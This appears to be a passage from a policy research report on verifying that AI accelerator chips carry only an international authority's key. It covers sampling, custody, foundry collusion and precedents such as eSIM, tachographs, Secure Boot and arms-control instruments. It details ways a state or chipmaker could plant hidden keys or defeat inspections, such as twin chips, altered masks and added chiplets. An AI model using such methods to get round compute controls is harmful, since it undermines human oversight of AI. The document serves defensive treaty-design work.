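A purely random draw could miss a small test house or a mask set used for only a few wafers. To avoid this, the authority can group the chips by test house, mask set and lot, and draw at random within each group. Suppose a lot has 25 wafers, or 1,500 chips, so the 4 million chips come from about 2,670 lots. If 1,000 bad chips are all in one lot, opening one random chip from every lot gives a 67 per cent chance of finding a bad one, compared with 49 per cent for the same number drawn from the whole run. If the bad chips are instead spread across 1,000 lots, one in each,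 both methods give about 49 per cent, so covering every lot is no worse.

The same applies to test sites. Aarne and Petrie propose sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities and giving each customer a random mixture of devices. A cheat who had compromised one batch could not then ensure that it reached a friendly tester or buyer.

### Collecting the chips

The authority should draw most of its samples after delivery. If it drew them in the factory, a cheat would know which chips had not been sampled and could then program any fuses that were still blank. But after delivery, the chips are with owners who may be part of the fraud.

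Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar scheme for enforcing American export controls. The government would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Owners would use spare chips during the check and then get their own back. An authority that opened its samples would have to replace them permanently.

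An owner could send in a different chip with the right serial number on it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China. Dummy servers with copied labels allegedly replaced the missing ones during inspections. The authority should therefore have each sampled chip sign a fresh random number before anyone opens it.

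A dishonest chipmaker could get round that too, by making a clean twin of each bad chip with the same device secret. A thousand twins would cost about $30 million, which a government could afford. Inspectors can write random data into a Caliptra-style chip when it first starts, and a twin made before then would lack that data. It is also safer for inspectors to collect the chips than to have them shipped. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors arrive at random times with little warning, name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, and have the operator provide access to them.

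Once a chip is chosen, both sides should be able to account for it at every moment. Inspectors and the owner could photograph it, put it in a tamper-evident container sealed by both, and record each handover until the laboratory breaks the seals in front of witnesses. Aarne and Petrie call for similar packaging for shipments between factories.

### Duplicates and trade secrets

The chipmaker needs a way to challenge a bad result. The authority could collect two chips from the same wafer, open one and keep the other under seal for a second laboratory. The second chip would settle a dispute about the masks, because both chips should have the same circuits, but not one about the fuses, which may have been written differently on each chip. The chipmaker's engineers should therefore watch the fuses being read and receive copies of the original pictures.

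Chipmakers will also worry about what else the laboratory photographs. Anyone who buys an accelerator can open it, so a determined rival could already obtain most of what the pictures would reveal. The approved layout and the foundry's cell drawings, which the laboratory needs for comparison, are more sensitive. Limiting the comparison to the root of trust would protect most of the chipmaker's design but leave the rest of the chip unchecked.

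Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect secrets when inspectors check AI code and data, which could also apply to these pictures. Fixed software could compare the pictures with the layout and report only whether they match. If doubtful cases needed a closer look, they could go to a volunteer who stayed isolated or to an AI system whose memory the two sides wiped afterwards. Both sides would have to trust the computer used.

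The IAEA has dealt with a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy at uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuge design is sensitive. Its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but the two sides agree in advance on what the inspectors may do there. If the root of trust has a published design, pictures of that block would reveal only the foundry's standard cells, which are the same in every other chip made with that library.

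## What must still be trusted in foundries, packaging houses and test floors

Most accelerators in a production run never reach a laboratory, so the authority's confidence in them depends on the firms that turned the approved layout into finished chips and on how closely it watched those firms.

### What can change after approval

The mask maker could alter a mask when producing it from the approved layout. The foundry could then use an altered mask for only some wafers, or change the doping of a few transistors.

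A foundry can also add a hidden circuit if the layout has enough empty space, and room to wire the circuit's parts together and connect it to a sensitive wire. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) measured the opportunities for this in more than 60 layouts of three circuits, to test published defences against tampering. Some defences had no effect, and others still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert known attacks. The researchers expected the foundry's deadline, usually about three months, to discourage attacks that required rearranging the layout. That looks optimistic, since the attackers in Knechtel's contest needed only tens of minutes per attempt.

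A packaging house could mount a substitute for the main chip or add a chiplet, a small die designed to share a package with others. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which mounts the main chip and its memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon containing the wires between them. A chiplet on those wires could replace approved code after the root of trust had checked it, and the main chip would still match its layout exactly.

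The test house usually handles the chip last, when it writes the fuses.

| Alteration | Who could make it | Fewest chips it could affect | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plate | Mask maker | Every chip from that mask set | Imaging a few chips from the set |
| Plate swapped for some wafers, or changed doping | Foundry | One wafer, or about 60 accelerators | Imaging a large sample, with doping-sensitive pictures of the signature check |
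| Substitute die | Packaging house | One | Comparing its identification number with the one from wafer test, though a careful cheat would copy the number |
| Added chiplet | Packaging house | One | X-raying every package |
| Extra or different key in the fuses | Test house | One | Reading every chip's fuses with the authority's own reader |

### Who does this work today

A chip company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to the magazine acmqueue (2020), but very few of them could add a key to an accelerator.

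TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expects it to have 44 per cent of the whole foundry market in 2026, and its share of advanced accelerators is larger. Samsung has some orders too, including one for Nvidia's Groq 3 processor. Samsung also makes base dies for the newest generation of memory stacks, so one accelerator package can contain logic from two foundries.

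TSMC does much of the packaging as well. Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for 2026 and 2027 (Chen and Chen, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, says CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 and the overflow has gone to specialist packaging firms such as SPIL and Amkor. It expects the shortage to ease only slightly by 2027. An authority would therefore have to follow the work to new sites, and chipmakers would resist any inspection that slowed production.

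Much of the testing goes to another Taiwanese company, King Yuan Electronics (KYEC). *Major Taiwan-based chip supplier to Nvidia announces plans* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes it as the world's largest specialist chip tester and a major supplier to Nvidia. KYEC tests wafers and packaged chips, and expects AI to provide two-thirds of its revenue by 2027, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. In October 2026 its board approved a deal for Nvidia to prepay for new testing capacity in the United States, the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported. This is normal business, but such close ties to a chipmaker make a tester a poor independent check on it.

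Some treaty proposals rely on the chip supply chain being concentrated. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would track new AI chips from production for the same reason.

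Concentration also makes collusion easier. A conspiracy might need only two or three firms, and a government with several of them in its territory could order them to cooperate. Baker and colleagues plan for a government that coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the inspectors, so inspectors cannot take the usual approach of trusting at least one of them. Attestation would not expose such a conspiracy (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

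### How NIST scores collusion

NIST has published a method for judging which combinations of firms are most dangerous. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. The analyst picks a goal an attacker might have, chooses a threat that would achieve it, and works out at which stages the threat is possible. After scoring each combination of colluding parties, the analyst uses the scores and the costs to decide which stages to protect.

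The scale runs from 0 to 10. A conspiracy of everyone who could contribute scores 10, and removing parties lowers the score. The scores only rank combinations of parties, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as a 4.

The white paper's first case study is a hardware Trojan, which could be inserted by the designer, the integrator (who combines the designer's circuits with purchased blocks) or the manufacturer. Together they score 10. The score is 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. The designer matters more than the manufacturer because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never activate. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect.

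The second case study is the theft of a design protected by logic locking, which adds gates that keep a chip from working properly until somebody loads a secret key. A conspiracy of the integrator, manufacturer, tester and user gets the top score of 10. The manufacturer is a strong attacker even alone, because it has seen many companies' designs, and becomes stronger with a user who can supply a working chip. Rekhi and colleagues do not rank the designer or the firm that loads the keys, because neither would need an attack to learn the secret.

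The Trojan ranking needs changes before an authority could use it to look for shadow keys. Rekhi and colleagues exclude provisioning because nobody can add a circuit at that stage, but a second key in a spare fuse slot needs no new circuit. They also treat packaging as part of manufacturing and say Trojans can enter a chip only before packaging. A chiplet added to the package would be an exception, and NIST plans to extend the method to packages that combine several dies.

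Testers aren't among the parties scored in the Trojan case, but the white paper calls testing a critical stage because a compromised tester would release chips that nobody had properly checked. A manufacturer that also tests its own chips needs no accomplice, so the score for a dishonest manufacturer understates the danger from such a firm.

A firm that both printed the wafers and wrote the fuses could alter a few wafers and know exactly which finished chips came from them. It would also supply both figures for the die count, which exposes missing chips only if the figures come from different people. These problems would hurt the authority more than any weakening of ordinary tests, which would rarely find a shadow key anyway. Where one firm does everything, the authority should count the wafers itself as they leave the production line.

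### Inspectors on the production line

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, its member states or both oversee the whole production process, particularly for flexHEG's guarantee processors.

Manufacturing machines could be locked to make only the approved design until a representative of the authority releases them. This would stop a foundry from secretly loading a different design, but it would not stop a mask maker from altering the approved mask. The authority would also have to compare each mask with the layout and lock the settings that control doping. Locking the machines would also mean trusting their manufacturer.

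The authority would keep inspectors on site at all times, for example one from each major bloc, supported by cameras and strict access controls. Factory employees would be screened for links to intelligence agencies. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so two blocs with one post each at six sites would need about 60. That is cheap, but one person can't see much of a large factory. The inspectors would probably be most useful at a few points, such as where plates enter the building, where wafers leave it and where the tester writes the fuses.

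Somebody other than the manufacturer, ideally the authority, several member states or both, would test every guarantee processor. The chips would go to randomly chosen test sites and travel in tamper-evident packaging. The packaging matters most for bare dies going from the foundry to the packaging house, since a die swapped on the way could pass through the remaining steps as genuine.

Finally, the authority would publish the whole process and have specific groups, including intelligence agencies, regularly try to compromise production, with a reward if they succeeded. Publishing should add little risk because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, the main attackers would be the member states, which would know how the system worked anyway.

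Unlike the other measures, the attacks would also produce evidence of how well the system works. If 20 independent attempts to slip altered chips through all failed, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of such attempts. This estimate would apply only to the methods that the attackers tried, and an intelligence agency might keep its best method to itself.

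### Would production still be the weakest link?

Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of this system would probably make production harder to attack than the finished devices. A cheater would have to compromise several machines without the inspectors noticing, alter particular batches, rig the random assignment, control the test site that received those batches, and get past the final sampling.

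The argument for layered checks depends on the layers being "largely independent". Suppose there are four layers, and each misses an altered batch half the time. If the misses are independent, the batch gets past all four about 6 per cent of the time. If one government controls three of the layers, only the fourth can catch the batch, which then gets through half the time. Who staffs the layers matters more than how many there are, and no bloc should be able to disable more than one on its own.

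Baker and colleagues are more doubtful than Aarne and Petrie about security features in AI chips, and list untrusted supply chains among several "severe, unsolved" problems. They say that extensive design disclosure and hardware checks could "perhaps" solve this one. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Baker and colleagues discuss the accelerator itself, while Aarne and Petrie's strictest measures are for a separate small chip.

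If a guarantee processor measured 50 square millimetres, a wafer would hold about 1,300 of them. Making 4 million would take about 3,100 wafers, compared with about 67,000 for the same number of accelerators. The authority could plausibly reserve a production line for the guarantee processors and lock its machines, but it couldn't do this with TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which also serve other customers and, according to Zeng, have a target of 165,000 wafers a month.

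Baker and colleagues' own paper gives evidence that finished devices are an easier target. A hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and secure computing features.

However, someone who physically attacks finished devices usually has to repeat the work on each one and may leave marks. A shadow key added during production would let an attacker unlock a whole batch remotely with no sign of tampering. A state that wanted thousands of unlocked accelerators might therefore prefer to attack production, while one that wanted to steal a single model would probably attack a finished device. Aarne and Petrie's claim is plausible for guarantee processors made on a dedicated line with inspectors from rival blocs, but unproven for accelerators from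 an ordinary commercial foundry. Nobody has yet tried the system on either.

### Accredited foundries

A buyer can use a foundry that a government has vetted instead of watching one that it distrusts. Baker and colleagues mention the US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible model. Trippel, Shin and colleagues report that by 2005 the American government already considered untrusted foundries the most significant weakness in its microelectronics supply chain.

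Accreditation reduces the need to trust individual employees and foreign governments, but the buyer has to trust the government that does the vetting. This suits the Pentagon, which is vetting suppliers for itself. But a certificate from Washington or Beijing would do little to reassure the other. If both governments had to approve the same plant, each would want its own people inside, and the result would be close to Aarne and Petrie's system.

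The most advanced plants are also too expensive to duplicate for this purpose. In 2019, Trippel, Shin and colleagues cited an estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion for one plant, and said such costs forced even governments to use outside foundries. An accredited plant would be more realistic for a small chip made on an older process.

Commercial buyers are unlikely to pay for accreditation, so the authority would have to make it compulsory. Jeremy Muldavin, who represented a standards committee of the engineering society SAE at a NIST workshop in 2024, said that the market showed very little preference for an assured supply and would go back to buying cheaply (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

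### Splitting manufacture between firms

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a second firm adds the rest of the wiring. The first foundry sees millions of gates without most of the connections between them, so it has trouble finding the signature check and connecting a hidden circuit to it.

Splitting fabrication between two firms reduces the trust needed in the first foundry, but the second firm sees more of the design and could change it. The two firms have to align their layers within nanometres, and each can blame the other for faulty chips.

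Split manufacture relies on keeping the design secret from the first foundry, which conflicts with the authority's need for an open root of trust. A foundry with the published design could search for matching groups of cells, and the key memory would be easy to recognise. A dishonest designer could also tell the foundry where to look. The method was meant for an honest designer who distrusts the factory, so it would add little here.

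### Recording who handled each chip

Traceability schemes give each chip a record of where it was made and who handled it. Industry participants at a NIST workshop in April 2025 named such records as their top priority, according to NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop*. NIST held a second workshop in January 2026, with speakers from companies including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Volkswagen.

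The participants agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi) reports that companies were willing to agree on standards but reluctant to share proprietary data, and that nobody had settled who would pay. Packages that combine chiplets from several suppliers made the problem more urgent, because the buyer has to check a network of firms. NIST planned to start building a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on it in spring 2027. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026) suggests pilot projects and purchasing rules to encourage adoption.

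A good custody record would help the authority find missing dies, undeclared factories and chips with unexplained detours. It would also show which other chips to examine after the laboratory found a bad one. But it shows only who had each chip, so an altered chip from a declared factory would have a perfect record. The authority would also have to trust whoever made the entries. The two firms in each handover could reduce that problem by signing separately, so that a false entry would require both to cooperate.

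### A separate guard chip

Moving the signature check to a separate chip changes which firms the authority has to trust. This chip, a guarantee processor, could be made on an older process, so it wouldn't have to come from TSMC's newest lines. Many more foundries could make it, so rival blocs could each choose one.

The guard has to stay simple for this to work. However, Petrie and Aarne would also like the guard to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations, to check that the accelerator is doing what its owner claims. Doing this for just one of the 192 main processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Providing that much computing power on an older process would make the guard larger, hotter and more expensive to inspect.

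They also suggest using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic comes from a configuration file loaded after manufacture. Its regular structure should make physical changes easier to spot. The authority could also load different but equivalent configurations into different chips, so a foundry could not know in advance where the signature check would be, even if the check's design were public. This achieves the aim of split manufacture without a secret design. But the authority would have to protect the configuration file and the process of loading it, because anyone who could replace the file could replace the signature check.

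A separate guard also adds a step where somebody can cheat. If the guard is part of the accelerator's die, the same masks print both, so nobody can divert an accelerator before it has a guard. If a board assembler attaches the guard later, it could leave some accelerators unguarded or add a connection that bypasses the guard. Petrie and Aarne accept that guards fitted after manufacture would need extra supply chain security and would be easier to detach.

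The authority could reduce this risk by having the guard do something that the accelerator can't work without. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network card that connects accelerators in different servers. Cloud companies such as Amazon already use their own cards in place of Nvidia's in Nvidia systems. An accelerator without its approved card would still run alone, but it could not easily join a large cluster. Inspectors would then need to watch board and card assembly closely, but could leave most checks on the accelerator's own production to the sampling laboratory.

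## Earlier cases: SIM chips, truck recorders, PCs and arms inspection

Nobody has built an AI chip with an international authority's key, but makers of phone chips, truck recorders and PCs have been installing an outside body's key in their products for years. Nuclear arms inspectors have worked on the related problem of how two states that distrust each other can both rely on one measuring instrument.

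### Embedded SIMs

An embedded SIM, or eSIM, is a chip that can download a mobile subscription instead of arriving with one already loaded. The chip must reject subscriptions from impostors, and the operator must be sure it is sending the subscription's secret keys to a genuine chip. Each side checks the other's certificate, and both certificates lead back to a root that belongs to GSMA, the mobile industry's association.

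GSMA recognises outside organisations as certificate issuers, listed in its *eSIM Certificates*, and doesn't run the root itself. Under GSMA's certificate policy (2026), an issuer can use a private key only when several people, each holding part of the data that activates it, act together. Competing manufacturers copy the public root certificate into their chips in their own factories, under licence from GSMA.

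GSMA's main power over these manufacturers is that it can withhold certificates. GSMA's *SGP.24 v2.6.1* (2025) requires a manufacturer to show, before it gets a certificate, that its chip works as specified and meets security requirements, and that the production site has passed an audit. Without a certificate, the chip can't prove to an operator's server that it is genuine.

GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023) describes site audits in which two auditors from different companies spend several days reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. In one test, the factory processes a sample data file before the visit and a second one in front of the auditors. The audited firm pays, applies months ahead and agrees the dates and agenda, so it has plenty of time to fix or hide problems. An authority could also pair auditors, with one from each rival bloc,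 but would want their visits to be unannounced.

Some firms that package and test chips are already used to such visits. GSMA's *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)* lists plants belonging to ASE and to Amkor, which also takes some of TSMC's overflow packaging for AI chips. Both firms have at least accepted that an outside body may inspect how they handle someone else's keys.

However, the audits do not cover the stages at which a designer or foundry could build in a second key. GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2024), the standard that the auditors apply, covers creating certificates, preparing data and loading it into finished chips, but not software development, chip design or manufacture.

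GSMA doesn't ask for exclusivity either. Its policy allows one chip to hold root keys from several issuers, so that it can work in different regions. Harald Welte, a telecoms engineer, wrote on a mailing list of the open-source project Osmocom (2024) that devices sold in China apparently have to contain a Chinese root as well as GSMA's, and that only the chip's manufacturer can install extra roots. A bloc of countries might ask for the same arrangement in AI accelerators, but the chip would then have to require approval from every root instead of any one.

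### The Kigen compromise

In 2025 the research laboratory Security Explorations broke into an eSIM card that ran software from the British company Kigen and had genuine GSMA certificates. *eSIM security* describes how the researchers installed a malicious app on the card, using publicly known keys from a test subscription. The card's software didn't check that apps used data as the correct type, so the app could read memory it shouldn't have had access to. The researchers say that Oracle, which owns the Java Card technology that eSIM apps use, played down similar flaws they reported to it in 2019.

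The researchers extracted the private key that identified the card. With it, a program on an ordinary computer could impersonate the card and download subscriptions in readable form from operators including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. The researchers had bought all the subscriptions themselves. They also put a copy of an Orange subscription into a second phone, which began to receive the first phone's calls and messages.

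The operators' servers apparently didn't react when one chip identity turned up in several countries. An authority should at least watch for an accelerator that seems to be in two places at once, since that would suggest somebody had stolen its device key.

GSMA's root key was present and genuine throughout. In July 2025, the researchers also discovered that Kigen's firmware contained three secret keys, which they could use to overwrite part of the firmware. Anyone who had broken into one card could read the keys. The researchers couldn't decide whether this was a faulty update function or a deliberate backdoor. They were suspicious partly because the function could change only a fraction of the firmware and could also undo its changes. More than four weeks after they reported it, Kigen had not replied.

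GSMA's technical specification requires software updates to be secure but lets each manufacturer decide how to carry them out. GSMA's key therefore controlled which subscriptions the chip would accept, but keys outside GSMA's control protected the software that enforced that restriction. An authority that left firmware updates to the chipmaker would repeat this mistake.

Kigen and Security Explorations disagreed about the cause of the first break-in. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) blames the test subscription, which the whole industry uses to test radios, and points out that an attacker would need physical access to the chip as well as the public keys. Security Explorations replied that the test subscription only provided access, and that the software flaws would still be there for anyone who found another way in. Security Explorations has the stronger argument,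 since Kigen's own patch also hardened the software that runs apps.

Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 and sent the patch to its customers. When the researchers asked for a copy to test, Kigen refused because they weren't customers. It offered to collect their cards by courier, patch them and send them back. A treaty would have to give the authority the right to examine every update before any chip received it.

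GSMA published a safer test subscription and withdrew the old ones. In Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme* (2025), GSMA confirmed that certification is compulsory for manufacturers, but said that the flaws were "not within the scope of the initial programme" and that it was reconsidering the scope. The card had passed every check GSMA required, but none of them tested for this kind of fault.

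Withdrawing trust from chips already in use is also difficult. GSMA has a procedure for revoking a manufacturer's certificate, but Security Explorations knew of no certificate that Kigen had revoked, and estimated that revocation would mean replacing millions of certificates. Security certifications last five years, but the researchers found chips with certificates valid for 100 years and, in one case, 7,984. If accelerators' certificates expired after a year or two, the authority could stop trusting a suspect model by not renewing its certificates, without having to revoke them.

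### Truck recorders

The tachograph, a recorder in trucks and buses, is the closest existing parallel to an international authority's key. It logs driving and rest times so that inspectors can enforce European limits on drivers' working hours. Drivers, haulage companies, workshops and inspectors each have their own type of smart card. The recorder and the card check each other's certificates before they exchange data.

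The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the root authority for these certificates, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *JRC supports new generation of tachographs*. Each country has its own certificate authority, which needs a certificate from the European root, according to documentation from the software company Nexus. Countries also submit their rules to the root authority for approval. It approved Transpordiamet's *MSA Certificate Policy for the Smart Tachograph in Estonia* (2020) about three weeks before the policy took effect.

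Competing manufacturers install the root's public key in their recorders and cards. They can't sell a model until a national authority has granted it type approval, which requires three certificates. One confirms that the model does what the regulations require, another that it has passed a security evaluation, and the third that it works with other makers' equipment. The Joint Research Centre, which also runs the root, issues the third from its own laboratory (*Legal status of Digital Tachograph System, European Root Policy, Version 2.1*). Approved workshops install and seal each recorder and inspect it at least every two years.

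The best-known truck recorder frauds tamper with the measurements rather than the cryptography. A driver who holds a magnet against the gearbox sensor can make a moving truck look parked, and the recorder then signs a false record with a genuine key. An AI chip with perfect keys would have a similar weakness if it enforced a computing limit but measured its computing wrongly. Reviewers would have to trace the wires that carry the measurements as carefully as those that carry the keys.

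The tachograph shows that a public body can hold a root key for an industry of competing firms in many countries. However, those countries share a legislature and a court that can settle disputes, and the United States and China do not. The European root key certifies only the identity of cards and recorders. It doesn't sign the recorder's software, so its operator has never been able to decide what a device may run, which an accelerator authority could do.

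Approved private workshops in Europe already inspect millions of sealed truck recorders on a schedule. These regular inspections are worth copying for any accelerator that leaves the factory with an open key slot.

### PCs

Secure Boot checks the first software that a PC starts after its firmware. The manufacturer usually holds the top-level key, called the Platform Key, and the enrolment keys are on the level below. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* states that "any entity" with an enrolment key can update two lists, one of approved signers and one of banned software.

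Microsoft holds one of the enrolment keys and several entries on the approved list. Microsoft says that every Windows device since Secure Boot was introduced has had the same set of Microsoft certificates. Rival manufacturers install them because customers expect a PC to start Windows.

Manufacturers that want Microsoft's certification run its test kit on their own machines and submit the results. Among other things, the Secure Boot tests check that Microsoft's certificates are in the right places, which software can do in moments by reading the machine's certificate lists. But a machine can pass this check and still have an untrustworthy key above those certificates, as the PKfail machines did. The test kit would also be of little use against a dishonest manufacturer, which could submit results from a different machine.

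Secure Boot is designed to let manufacturers add their own keys, and on most PCs the owner can add more or turn it off. This is good for PC owners, but an accelerator that allowed such changes would not be under the authority's control.

Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates in 2026 was a rare test of how to change a root key in devices already sold. The original certificates dated from 2011 and the replacements from 2023. The original enrolment certificate expired in June, Microsoft gave 27 June as the expiry date for another that approves third-party software, and the one that signs Windows itself expired on 19 October. Many PCs made since 2024 came with the replacements, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026*, and Windows updates were to deliver them to most of the rest. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows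 devices* (2026) warned that some machines would need extra steps.

Microsoft needed each manufacturer's cooperation for this, because a new enrolment key normally has to be signed with the Platform Key. Some older machines also needed new firmware. A PC that missed the change still starts, but it can no longer receive security updates for the software that runs before Windows.

An authority couldn't safely copy this procedure, because the rewritable memory that makes it possible would also let a chipmaker or owner add a key after inspection. The authority would have to rely on reserve keys printed in the chip. Microsoft's certificates lasted 15 years, much longer than most data centres keep an accelerator, so a few reserves would probably be enough.

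An accelerator would also need a different rule for missed updates from a PC. Microsoft lets outdated PCs keep running because stopping them would hurt millions of customers. In the flexHEG proposal, a chip that missed its update could stop working, so a botched key change could shut down every data centre in the scheme. The authority would have to start using a new key well before it retired the old one.

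### Arms inspection instruments

A treaty that limits nuclear warheads may require an inspector to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning the warhead's secret design. Engineers therefore put an "information barrier" between the radiation detector and the display. The barrier processes the secret measurements internally and shows only whether the object matches what the owner declared.

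When an inspector uses an instrument to check that a warhead is real, the state that owns the warhead, called the host, fears that the instrument will secretly record the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has altered it to approve a fake. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Measurement Systems* points out that each side will usually want to be the last to handle the instrument, but only one can be.

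The inspection rules in New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, largely favoured the host. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that inspectors had to send any equipment of their own 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between visits. The paper calls this kind of access a prime opportunity for tampering.

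*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification* proposes a fairer procedure:

1. The two sides design the instrument together.
2. The host examines several copies and confirms that none of them would leak its secrets.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random to use on the visit.
4. The inspector picks one or more of the others at random to be sent back for examination.

The host is the last to have access to every copy, but doesn't know which one the inspector will use. The spares have never been near a warhead, so the host can let them leave the country.

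The number of spares matters. Suppose the host examines m copies and tampers with k of them, and the inspector uses one and takes r others home. If the home laboratory always recognises tampering, the chance that the host deceives the inspector without being caught is:

P = (k/m) × C(m − k, r) / C(m − 1, r)

If there are ten copies and the inspector takes home one spare, the host's best choice is to alter five, which succeeds 28 per cent of the time. If the inspector takes home all nine spares, the host can alter only one copy and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Adding more copies lowers the risk further but never removes it.

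An authority that reads fuses on a test floor could use this procedure for its own readers. The chipmaker would worry that a reader might copy device secrets or write to the fuses, and the authority would worry that the test house had altered the reader to show the right hash. The authority could bring ten readers, let the chipmaker examine them all, then use one and take the others home. The readers cost little compared with the chips, so bringing ten or twenty per visit would be practical.

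For the accelerators themselves, the authority would still need a large random sample.

### A trial between Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway put part of this into practice. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, so they had to work together without spreading weapons knowledge. According to UK government slides (2012), each country built a prototype information barrier from one agreed design in 2009, and a second joint system followed in 2010.

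The engineers tested the equipment on cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for the material in a warhead. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that using this substitute let both teams discuss every technical problem freely. An authority could similarly ask rival blocs to develop inspection methods on an open-source test chip, which holds no trade secrets, before they argue about a commercial one.

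The two countries also rehearsed inspections. Slides published by JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, describe a 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear state called "Torland" and Britain played "Luvania", whose inspectors monitored the dismantling of a pretend weapon. In 2010 they swapped roles, so each side had to practise both seeking access and limiting it. The same exercise would be useful for a chipmaker's engineers and the authority's inspectors.

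Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had a reason to sabotage the other's equipment. Their work is good evidence that two states can agree on a design and build it separately, but it doesn't show that their methods would catch a hostile intelligence service.

### Building with parts that people can see

Other researchers would avoid modern chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites an earlier proposal to use computers from the 1980s, whose chips have features large enough to inspect easily. The paper's own design has no digital processor and uses about 500 separate resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, each around a centimetre in size. The inspector receives only two sets of counts.

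A licence checker may be small enough to make with old chip technology, though an accelerator is not. Petrie estimated that one of his off-switches would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had about 29,000, with features around 3 micrometres wide, which are visible under an ordinary optical microscope. A separate licence checker made with such old technology would be slow, but it could take several seconds to check a signature because it would do so only once a month.

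An inspector could then photograph the whole checker in an afternoon, perhaps without an electron microscope. But the accelerator would still need circuits to stop it when the checker did not give approval, and those circuits would be on the modern chip, where they are hardest to inspect.

### How far the cases carry over

| Case | Presence | Enforcement | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded SIMs | Good evidence, since operators' servers refuse chips without a valid GSMA certificate | GSMA's root controls subscriptions but not the chip's own software | Not sought, as chips may hold several roots |
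| Truck recorders | Good evidence from type approval and laboratory tests | The root controls identities but not the recorder's software | Not tested in the root's own scheme |
| PCs | Good evidence from simple software tests | Partial, since owners can usually turn the check off | Not sought, as makers and owners may add keys |
| Arms instruments | No signing key, so each side compares copies with the agreed design | Both sides test the instrument's answers | Sought, through examination of the spares, but only in proposals and trials between allies |

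One objection to using the first three cases as precedents is that the manufacturers wanted to comply. A phone chip without GSMA's certificate is useless to most operators, and a PC that couldn't start Windows would be hard to sell. The outside key makes these products more valuable, whereas an authority's key would make an accelerator less attractive to any customer who wanted to escape the limits.

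Tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours, are a partial precedent for getting manufacturers to install an outside authority's key. Some hauliers would pay extra for a recorder that under-reported driving time, but manufacturers install the European root key because the law bars other recorders from the market. If the main chip-buying states allowed only approved accelerators in their data centres, chipmakers would have a similar reason to install the authority's key. This would not work on a state that wanted unapproved accelerators for itself and could order a domestic firm to make them.

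Commercial pressure also encourages manufacturers to include the required key but doesn't deter them from adding others. A manufacturer loses sales if the required key is missing, but customers rarely notice an extra one. Kigen's cards and the PKfail computers sold normally with keys that shouldn't have been there or that nobody had declared.

The second part of the objection is that none of the three schemes tried to exclude a shadow key planted by a state, and the cases are not reassuring on this point. GSMA and Microsoft openly allow additional keys. Kigen's three keys got through a compulsory certification that included laboratory testing, and independent researchers found them only after about a year of work on the cards.
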